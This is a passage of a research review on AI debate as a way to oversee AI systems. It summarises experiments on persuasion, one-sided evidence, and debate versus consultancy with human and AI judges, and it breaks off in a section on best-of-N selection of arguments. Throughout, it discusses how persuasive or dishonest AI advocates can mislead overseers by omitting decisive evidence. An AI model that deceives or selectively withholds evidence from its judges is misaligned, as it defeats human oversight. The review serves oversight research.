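The number of verdicts changed by an average shift in opinion depends on how many judges are near the dividing line. Suppose judges rate their belief in X from 0 to 100 and pick X if they end above 50. The first column of the table gives their ratings after one transcript. A second transcript, with better-chosen arguments, leaves every judge a few points higher. The table uses two shifts from the AI persuasion experiments: the 2.3 points that open-source models gained from best-of-N sampling, and the 4.6-point difference between AI and elite debaters.

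| Judges' ratings after the first transcript | Verdicts changed by 2.3 points | Verdicts changed by 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50, standard deviation 10 | 9% | 18% |
| Centred on 50, standard deviation 20 | 5% | 9% |
| Centred on 30, standard deviation 10 | 2% | 4% |
| Half centred on 20 and half on 80, standard deviation 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The second transcript is the same in every row, but it changes more than 60 times as many verdicts among undecided judges as among divided ones. The panels in the first and last rows would both have split evenly after the first transcript, so we can't tell from the split alone how easily other arguments could have changed it. Asking judges for their confidence as well as their choice would distinguish undecided panels from divided ones.

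Even in the top row, prior beliefs and other differences between judges explain most of the disagreement. If half the judges read each transcript and the second one is 4.6 points better, the transcript share is only about 0.03. Yet choosing the second transcript over the first would raise X's chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent, which is a large gain for somebody trying to win a debate or for a training process that rewards winning.

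The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, but in the 2026 comparison, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the position and 3.7 points among those who agreed relatively strongly. People who already agree have less room to move, which may partly explain the difference. Better-chosen arguments can therefore do more to win over opponents than an average suggests, although opponents also have to move further before they agree.

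### From opinions to questions with a right answer

Nearly all these measurements concern political opinions, which differ from the questions in an AI debate in ways that affect both the force of arguments and the weight of prior belief. Prior belief should usually weigh less in an AI debate. People have spent years forming views on abortion or a presidential candidate, and those views may be part of how they see themselves, whereas a judge who must decide what happened in an unfamiliar story has little to defend. The 2026 experiments provide some support for this, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

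However, people do hold prior beliefs about some factual questions. One claim in the experiments on argument quality was that human activity is primarily responsible for climate change. That question has a right answer but still divides Americans by party. Judges could have equally firm views about questions in medicine or economics. AI debate results split by judges' prior beliefs provide a more direct test, because those judges had to choose an answer.

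The force of individual arguments probably varies more on factual questions than on questions like whether abortion should be legal, which no single fact settles and where each argument can move opinion only a little. On a factual question, such as who was in the house on the night of a murder, a single quotation can settle the answer. If a judge is 95 percent sure of Y (odds of 19 to 1), it would take five arguments that each double the odds for X before the judge favored X. One fact that multiplied the odds for X by 100 would be enough, and would leave the judge at about 5 to 1 for X.

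Experiments on political persuasion can't detect differences of that size because they don't test decisive arguments, so their small effects are a poor guide to questions on which one fact matters far more than the rest. If the transcript contains that fact and the judge understands it, the judge should reach the verdict it supports, almost regardless of prior belief. Without that fact, the judge has only the weaker arguments, and their effects may be about as small as those in the political experiments. Liu and colleagues changed mainly the style of one side's argument in the detective-story debates, and verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points, about the same as the typical difference between two versions of a persuasive message.

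## Whether people allow for arguments they have not seen

As in the example of the ten facts, leaving out arguments easily misleads a judge who takes a one-sided case at face value, but has much less effect on a judge who allows for what is missing. The economic theory in which buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news assumes that people make this allowance, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

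### Predicting a verdict from half the case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made it as easy as they could for people to allow for the side they had not heard. They gave 137 students summaries of six court cases. In one, a union official named David Thornton visits a drugstore to talk to its employees. The manager tells him to see them in a back room during their breaks, and when Thornton refuses, the manager has him arrested for trespassing. Thornton sues for false arrest. His side argues that the store had let him talk to employees on the shop floor for three years and now wanted to intimidate him. The store argues that the union contract gave the manager the right to insist on the back room.

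Some of the students read both sides' arguments and voted as jurors. The others read either just the background to each case or the background and one side's arguments, then guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly stated that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so a student who had read only Thornton's side could work out roughly what the store would argue.

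Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. The jurors themselves guessed 11.3. The gap of 2.8 votes between the two one-sided groups is modest, and may mean that people made some allowance for the other side. The experiment can't show how much, because no group believed that the jurors had also read only one side.

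The gap widened when the arguments were longer. In another experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers in two of the cases, with nearly four minutes for each side. The average guess was 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after the defendant's and 9.9 after both.

The researchers also asked each student for a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number of votes. Students who had read one side gave narrower ranges than those who had read both, 10.4 votes wide against 11.1. Their ranges should have been wider, since they had to guess at the missing arguments as well as the jurors' reactions. Their guesses were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues' explanation is that people seem to take consistency in what they read as a sign that they are right, and one side's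 arguments are more consistent than both sides' together.

Reading only one side distorted predictions most when the jurors split almost evenly, and when both sides' arguments were strong and about equally persuasive. Two copies of the same AI model debating a hard question could easily produce such arguments, so omitting arguments may mislead judges most in debates that look well balanced.

A final experiment suggests why people allow too little for the missing side. Each of 149 students read one side's arguments in one case and the opposite side's in another. Half of them were first asked whether they expected the absent side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average they expected the absent side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so people apparently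 allow too little for those arguments because they give them little thought, not because they have a low opinion of them.

### Half an article

Those students knew they were reading one side, but the participants in an experiment by Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (*The illusion of information adequacy*, 2024) had no such warning. The researchers asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up, and to recommend whether the school should merge with another. Every version included the same neutral piece of information, but the arguments differed.

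| Arguments in the article | People | Recommended merging | Expected share of others who would agree with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for merging, three for staying separate | 252 | 55% | 62% |
| Three for merging | 503 | 88% | 68% |
| Three for staying separate | 506 | 23% | 65% |

People who had read half the arguments rated their information as highly as people who had read all of them, with an average difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They felt just as competent to decide and were more confident in their recommendations (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

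Treating the two one-sided articles as two equally common transcripts gives a transcript share of about 0.43. The gap between AI and elite human debaters would produce a share of only about 0.03. But the two articles are opposite extremes, and a random draw of arguments would usually be less one-sided.

The researchers then gave half of the people in each one-sided group a second article with the missing arguments. They expected first impressions to be hard to reverse, and most people kept their original recommendation. But 36 percent of those who had first read the case for merging changed theirs, as did 32 percent of those who had first read the case for staying separate. If nearly everyone who changed moved towards the arguments they had just read, support for merging fell from 88 to about 52 percent in the first group and rose from 23 to about 55 percent in the second. That fits the researchers'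 finding that both groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as people who had read everything at once. On those figures, the transcript share drops almost to zero. Average confidence also fell, from 71 to 67.

Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could not have known that anything was missing, and that few would have had firm opinions about an invented school. They contrast their result with a 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people with strong views did not move closer to agreement after reading evidence on both sides. A judge who has never thought about the question is more like the readers of the school article, and should be easier to mislead with half the arguments and easier to correct with the rest than one with strong views.

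### Choosing what to read

In both experiments, the researchers decided what people read. A judge who can ask questions or choose which arguments to read does part of the selecting. People tend to look for information that agrees with them, which psychologists call selective exposure. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of this tendency, with just under 8,000 participants in total. In a typical study, people made a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then chose articles to read from a list of titles, half of which supported their decision.

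People were almost twice as likely to choose supporting information as opposing information. The standardised difference, $d$, which measures the preference in units of the spread between people, was 0.36. It varied a good deal with the circumstances:

| Condition | Preference for supporting information ($d$) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 |
| Issue closely tied to people's values | 0.51 |
| Issue not closely tied to their values | 0.24 |
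| People with low confidence in their view | 0.45 |
| People with high confidence in their view | 0.23 |
| Supporting information of low quality | 0.00 |
| Opposing information more useful for the task | −0.39 |

A preference of 0.36 means that about two choices in three favour the person's existing view. A judge who starts out 60 percent sure of Y and opens three arguments will, on average, read about one more argument for Y than for X. If each argument doubles the odds for its side and the judge takes them all at face value, one extra argument raises the judge's belief in Y from 60 to 75 percent. A second judge who starts out 60 percent sure of X would move just as far toward X, although both chose from the same pool.

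The preference reversed when people needed the opposing information, for example to prepare a rebuttal for an upcoming debate. They were then about twice as likely to choose the other side's material, although this result comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. A person judging an AI debate wants to reach the right answer but has no rebuttal to prepare. Having something at stake doesn't seem to be enough to reverse the preference. People whose choice had important consequences for them, such as winning a prize if it was correct, preferred supporting information about as much as everyone else did.

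Technical questions seldom involve a judge's values, so selective exposure should be at the weaker end of the range. However, people who doubted their own views were more likely to avoid challenges to them, and a judge supervising an AI system that knows far more than they do may well have such doubts. Most participants were university students, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier, so these figures are only a rough guide to how a trained judge would behave.

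### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

A habit of watching one news channel can shape what somebody knows for years, unlike a single choice from a list of articles. In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), 92 percent of them called themselves Republicans. Broockman and Kalla offered a randomly chosen 40 percent of the viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox on weekday evenings, and checked with weekly quizzes that they did. Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022) reports that the paid viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for almost four weeks.

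The two channels covered different facts. CNN concentrated on the severity of the COVID-19 pandemic and on President Trump's handling of it. Fox barely mentioned that infection rates were much higher in the United States than in other countries. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that a channel selectively reports information that helps its side.

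The paid viewers became 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. They were 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden, Trump's opponent, would end police funding. They trusted Trump less but didn't trust Biden more. Their party loyalties stayed the same, and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing mostly did too.

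They also became more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake by Trump. Some of them learned to allow for that omission after a few weeks of seeing what Fox left out, though they had not learned to do so from years of watching the channel. The experiment showed that people with strong prior beliefs can take in facts they would not have looked for. But CNN also selects what it reports, and the experiment couldn't show whether viewers' opinions became more accurate overall.

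Two months later, most of the effects had faded and the viewers had largely returned to Fox and to their earlier opinions, although Kalla describes the later data as inconclusive. Broockman and Kalla have since published the experiment as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. A debate judge needs to remember the other side's arguments only until the verdict, so the fading matters less for AI debates than the finding that people stopped watching CNN once they were no longer paid to.

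### Judges who question the model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who did some of the selecting themselves while checking an AI system's answers. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most participants couldn't answer them unaided. The researchers told everyone that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

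In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, with two possible answers to choose from. GPT-3.5 got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, talked with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half of them first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, which they could use as a starting point for questioning GPT-3.5.

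| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| Participants after questioning the model, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The difference between 69 and 73 percent could easily be due to chance. People who hadn't seen the two arguments would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had seen them did about as well as the model.

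Reading the arguments made people more sceptical of the model. Talking with the model made the odds that participants gave its answer about five times as high if they hadn't read the two arguments, and about three times as high if they had. On the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. But the model was usually right, so people who hadn't read the arguments, and trusted it more, gave probabilities closer to the truth on average. Allowing for the other answer helps a judge only if the first answer is wrong often enough.

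Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still got that question right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to see how:

- In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time, because of how the person phrased the question or because of the randomness in its replies.
- In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both.
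- In the other 12, the conversation deserved little of the credit. Six people learned nothing useful, four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one looked elsewhere and one already knew the answer.

Good questions can therefore bring out arguments that a judge would otherwise miss. But 120 people didn't reach the right answer, even though the instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model. Recchia and colleagues also warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceived people consistently, or one whose mistaken beliefs were consistent with each other.

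The second experiment gave people much more freedom to find their own evidence. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list didn't help, since accuracy was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it.

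After researching GPT-4's answers, people were more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the experiment, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people raised their confidence whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A long wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who checks those will find support without reaching the mistake.

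The questions GPT-4 answered wrongly may also have been ones where the easiest sources to find online were misleading, so confirmation bias isn't the only possible explanation. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right 73 percent of the time, so there is no sign that the model's answers lowered accuracy overall. But ten people are too few to rule that out, and their scores varied widely.

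Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help a judge either. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a shorter version of the work, reanalyses an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that the extra messages did harm.

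### Both sides, wanted or not

Recchia and colleagues note that they tested only simple methods and say little about debate with several rounds. In their first experiment, neither argument addressed the other. In a full debate, an opponent presents the other side, so the judge doesn't need to look for it. The Fox viewers could also change the channel, but a judge has to read what the opponent writes.

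The experiments give this reply a good deal of support. Readers of half an article changed their recommendations once they had the other half, and Fox viewers learned from coverage they wouldn't have chosen. People who had to read an argument for each answer deferred less to the model. In each case, people had allowed too little for what they hadn't seen, but responded when somebody showed it to them. A judge therefore doesn't have to imagine the missing argument if an opponent can supply it.

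An opponent can't supply an argument that it doesn't know or has no room for, and a judge who has heard both sides may be no better at noticing the gap than one who has heard only one. In the school experiment, people who had read both sides considered their information exactly as adequate as people who had read one side did. A transcript that omits the decisive fact could feel just as complete as one that includes it. Judges may find it even harder to allow for such a fact than for a missing opponent. Brenner and colleagues could ask students about "the defendant's arguments", but after both sides have spoken, there is no obvious missing party to ask about.

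A judge's own questions can bring some selective exposure back into a debate. If the judge mostly asks for more detail on the answer that already seems right, the debaters will spend their words on that answer. Questions can also help, as they did in the computer science debates that Irving and Askell describe. The risk is lower if each debater also has turns in which they don't have to answer the judge's questions.

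The judge may also know before the debate begins which answer the AI system would give. Recchia and colleagues call the influence of this knowledge an "implicit consultancy effect", because the judge has in effect already consulted the system. For instance, someone checking whether a highly capable model is safe can guess that it will answer yes. In their first experiment, talking with the model multiplied the odds on its answer by between three and five. If knowing the system's answer had a similar effect, an opponent whose arguments each halved those odds would need about two of them to bring the judge back to the starting point, and a debate with three short turns leaves little room for more.

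## Whether hearing both sides improves verdicts in AI debates

If each advocate supplies what the other leaves out, judges should reach the right answer more often after hearing two advocates than after hearing one. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate. The earliest experiments instead compared judges who read arguments with judges who read none, and found that the arguments didn't help.

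### Readers who could look at the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts that the writer picked from the passage. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds to answer each question with the passage in front of them. For some questions they also saw the two writers' extracts, and for others both the extracts and the arguments. They did better with the extracts than with the passage alone, but adding the arguments did not improve their answers further.

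The two writers had worked independently, so neither could answer the other. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. The judges were the 16 best performers in a pilot. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, they were right 74.8 percent of the time with extracts alone and 72.2 percent when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

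Both results are weaker evidence against debate than the titles suggest. Readers could search the story for anything a writer had omitted, so an opponent had little to correct. The extracts, which did help, already came from both sides. Because no one read only one side, neither experiment measured the effect of adding a second advocate.

### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues used the same kind of story in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* but hid it from the judge. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The judge decided when to end the debate and lost a little of their score for each extra round.

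Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent in consultancies. Since judges did better in debates despite seeing less evidence, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the amount.

The researchers then labelled the causes of every wrong verdict, sometimes giving one session several labels. In about half of the wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In others, an honest consultant hadn't presented important evidence when it was needed, and honest debaters made the same mistake. Converting the published percentages back into sessions gives the following counts.

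| Wrong verdicts | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Important evidence was missing | 18 of 96 (19%) | 11 of 154 (7%) |
| Other causes only | 7 of 96 (7%) | 13 of 154 (8%) |
| Total | 25 of 96 (26%) | 24 of 154 (16%) |

Missing evidence accounts for the whole difference between debate and consultancy. The labellers knew the right answers, so they may have overestimated the importance of some omissions. But *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports similar results when AI models argued before human judges. The most common error in consultancy was again the judge's failure to extract key evidence, and most errors in debate came from the honest side's poor choice of quotations. Having an opponent therefore makes omissions less common, but some remain even when the honest debater has the evidence and a strong incentive to use it.

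Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78 percent of AI debates and 80 percent of AI consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges as a consultant, which left little for an opponent to correct. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right one. It was also a poor source of evidence, since about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

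### Judges with views about COVID-19

Almost none of those judges had an opinion before the debate began, because the questions were about invented stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates: 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Together, the judges assessed whether 121 factual claims about the disease were true or false. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, arguing for whichever position the researchers assigned and citing reference sources it was given. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions.

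| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15 points among those who accepted the consensus and 5 among the sceptics, though the 5-point gap could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but their test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13). The 896 sessions also came from only 68 people, so they provide weaker evidence than 896 independent sessions would.

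The two groups' general beliefs predicted their answers poorly. Both groups began with almost the same accuracy, perhaps because a person can accept that masks work and still not know how well cloth masks work. Judges' confidence in a particular answer mattered more. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62 percent of those with low confidence, 50 percent with moderate confidence and 33 percent with high confidence.

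The researchers tried claims about climate change as well, but only with AI judges, so the result for people rests on COVID-19 alone.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues looked for questions that have a right answer but that few people know much about. Their ten topics included nuclear fusion, images of black holes and molecules that are mirror images of those found in living things. About half of the judges in each condition held a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every position. Of the 507 human judgments, 92 followed a debate on the question being judged and 80 followed a consultancy.

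Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.25 percent before and 48.75 percent after. The debate group started 10 points lower, so its judges had more mistakes to correct, and comparing the two changes makes debate look better than it should. Comparing only the final accuracies avoids that problem, but a 9-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

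A fairer comparison separates the judges who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one. The published figures for both experiments allow this.

| Experiment | Format | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
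| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Debate did not correct mistaken judges more often than consultancy did in either experiment. Its only advantage was that it misled fewer of the judges who were already right. In the second experiment, debate misled 11 percent of them and consultancy misled 44 percent, a gap too large for chance or the unequal start to explain.

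The COVID-19 results also show how this comes about. Adding an opponent made both sides less persuasive, but it had a larger effect on the side arguing for the wrong answer. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of about half the judges who had been right, compared with only 15 percent when an opponent was present. Among judges who had been wrong, a lone consultant arguing for the right answer persuaded 75 percent, while debate corrected only 45 percent.

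Prior belief still strongly influenced judges. In the debate condition, accuracy among judges who held the false general belief rose from 20 to 44 percent, a large gain but still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy among those with the true belief rose from 62 to 70 percent. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own.

Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, although they were no more accurate. A developer wouldn't see this rise in confidence in the verdicts. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

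### AI judges

When AI models judged the same kinds of question, the results were mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for every type of AI judge they tried. Their most accurate judges were copies of GPT-4o given the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time after debates in which the debaters also knew those details.

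Debate was less successful in Carro and colleagues' study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, about as much as it fell after consultancy. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the arguments had more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

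The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate moved it slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after debate but rose from 11 to 21 percent after consultancy. If a judge who hears both sides picks out whatever suits its existing view, an opponent gives no protection. But the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective for sufficiently strong reasons, so it may have been following instructions rather than weighing the evidence.

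### The other case or the reply

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each side can respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) examined these two differences separately. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies.

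| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each case separately, with the two ratings averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, neither written in response to the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Showing the judge both cases accounted for 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate, so replies can account for at most the remaining 2. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in their 2024 experiments that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to AI judges.

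Even the last 2 points may not be due to replies, because the debates used a model trained to debate and the other formats used a model trained as a consultant. By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had at the start. The consultant quoted less than it had at the start, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Training against an opponent can therefore change which evidence a model offers in its opening statement, before it has anything to reply to. Arnesen and colleagues also found that judge accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters improved, but showed no clear trend as the consultants improved.

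This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, which depends on each side exposing the other's errors. It fits better with the error counts from the human experiments, where judges did worse in consultancy than in debate because important evidence was missing more often. An opening statement can supply such evidence as well as a rebuttal can.

Refutation may still be useful, though, since Llama 3 8B may have been bad at it. In a study by Michael and colleagues, human judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 out of 5 and people 2.5. In the debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer a lie. None of the experiments that found replies unhelpful to AI judges used human debaters or judges.

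### When nothing is hidden

Debate can't improve verdicts by supplying missing evidence when the judge already has all the evidence. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and showed the judge the full problem and the proposed solution. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether a stronger model's solution was correct after reading the stronger model's defence of it and, in debate, a critic's view. The consultant defended its own answer, so the researchers never forced it to argue for something it had judged false.

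The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no effect on the other two.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judges also treated it differently. In transcripts that ended in correct verdicts, one of these two judges had worked through the solution for itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It summarised what the critic said instead of testing it. The critic's relative ability and the judge's treatment of it always varied together, so five pairs of models are too few to show which matters more.

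The critic's first statement again accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Full debates and debates without rebuttals led to the same verdict on 94 to 99 percent of problems for the three pairs that benefited. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant, which provided more material from the proposer's side, didn't match the benefit of adding a critic.

The two sets of experiments gave consistent results about replies but differed in what made an opponent useful. In the story debates, an opponent only needs to have read the story to quote a passage the other side left out, and the judge can see at once that the passage matters. In the programming problems, the proposer fails to mention a bug in code that the judge can read, and an opponent helps only if it knows where the bug is. Most questions on which people would want help from a far more capable AI system probably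 involve both kinds of omission, and the second is harder to repair because the opponent has to find the flaw and the judge then has to check it.

### An advocate who is usually right

Most of these experiments made the lone consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy to beat. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks in their main experiments, which used AI judges. They then counted only the sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On tasks with a hidden article, the consultant chose the right answer 88 percent of the time. Judges on these tasks were more accurate with this consultant than with a debate in which one side had chosen its answer in the same way.

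The judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they did well only because it was usually right. In debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to notice a wrong one.

In the COVID-19 experiment, human judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84 percent of the sessions where it was right and 63 percent of those where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, a consultant that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would lead to more accurate verdicts than the debates did. But the rates might change, because an AI system's honest mistakes tend to fall on harder questions, where judges are less likely to catch them.

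Average accuracy may be the wrong goal if the verdicts are used for training. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. For the pairs of models that benefited, debate reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and did not much change how often they rejected right ones.

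The 2024 experiments also compared debate with giving the judge no arguments. When the article was hidden, most of the AI judges were more accurate after a debate than when they guessed from the question alone, but they were most accurate when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't clearly improve, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate without the debate.

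### Whether a second debate would agree

Hearing only one side makes judges' verdicts worse when the advocate is wrong and persuasive, and hearing the other side as well prevents much of that harm. But all the evidence for this is about average accuracy, which doesn't show how much each verdict depended on the transcript.

Average accuracy limits how often two debates on the same question can lead to different verdicts. Suppose two judges each read a separate debate, and accuracy is 84 percent, as in the debates between people. If every debate on a given question leads to the same verdict, the judges never disagree, and the verdict is wrong on 16 percent of questions. Disagreement is highest if every question has the same 84 percent chance of a right verdict in each debate. The judges then disagree on 27 percent of questions ($2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16$). This maximum rises to 42 percent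 at the 70 percent accuracy of the COVID-19 debates, and to 49 percent at the 58 percent accuracy of the debates on unfamiliar science, close to the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses. These maximums include disagreement between judges who would have differed even over the same transcript.

Some of the experiments came close to measuring whether different arguments would have changed the verdict. Michael and colleagues held more than one debate on some of their questions, but mention this only as a complication for their statistics. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates on 121 claims, or nearly four per claim. But each debate had only one human judge, who also shaped it by asking questions, so if two debates on a claim ended differently, the cause could be the arguments or the judges. The near-perfect agreement between an AI judge's verdicts with and without rebuttals shows only that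 later turns seldom changed the verdict. That makes it more important to know what would have happened if the same debaters had opened with different arguments.

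## Whether choosing the most persuasive arguments favours the truth

Best-of-N sampling keeps the argument most likely to persuade the judge, and training makes persuasive arguments more common. Neither process checks whether an argument is right. Making debaters more persuasive in this way will improve verdicts if it strengthens the case for the true answer more than the case for the false one, and worsen them if it helps the false answer more.

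A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose each side makes one argument, whose force is measured in log-odds. The true side's possible arguments have an average force of $m_T$ and a standard deviation of $s_T$, and the false side's have $m_F$ and $s_F$. If force follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ candidates is on average $c_N$ standard deviations above the mean, where $c_4$ is about 1.03 and $c_{16}$ about 1.77. After both sides have chosen, the true side's lead is

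$$(m_T - m_F) + c_N(s_T - s_F)$$

The average persuasiveness of each side's arguments sets the lead before selection, but only the difference in spread determines whether selection shifts that lead towards the true side or the false side. Suppose the true side starts with a lead of 0.5, so the judge picks it about 62 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 1 for the true side and 1.5 for the false side, and each side chooses its most persuasive argument from 16, the true side's chance falls to about 40 percent. If the two spreads are swapped, its chance rises to 80 percent. A dishonest debater with a few excellent misleading arguments among many poor ones therefore gains more from selection than an honest debater whose arguments are all decent.

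### The best of sixteen

The first strong evidence that selection can favour the truth came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. In each of three rounds, each debater's argument went through the following steps:

1. The debater model writes 16 versions of its argument.
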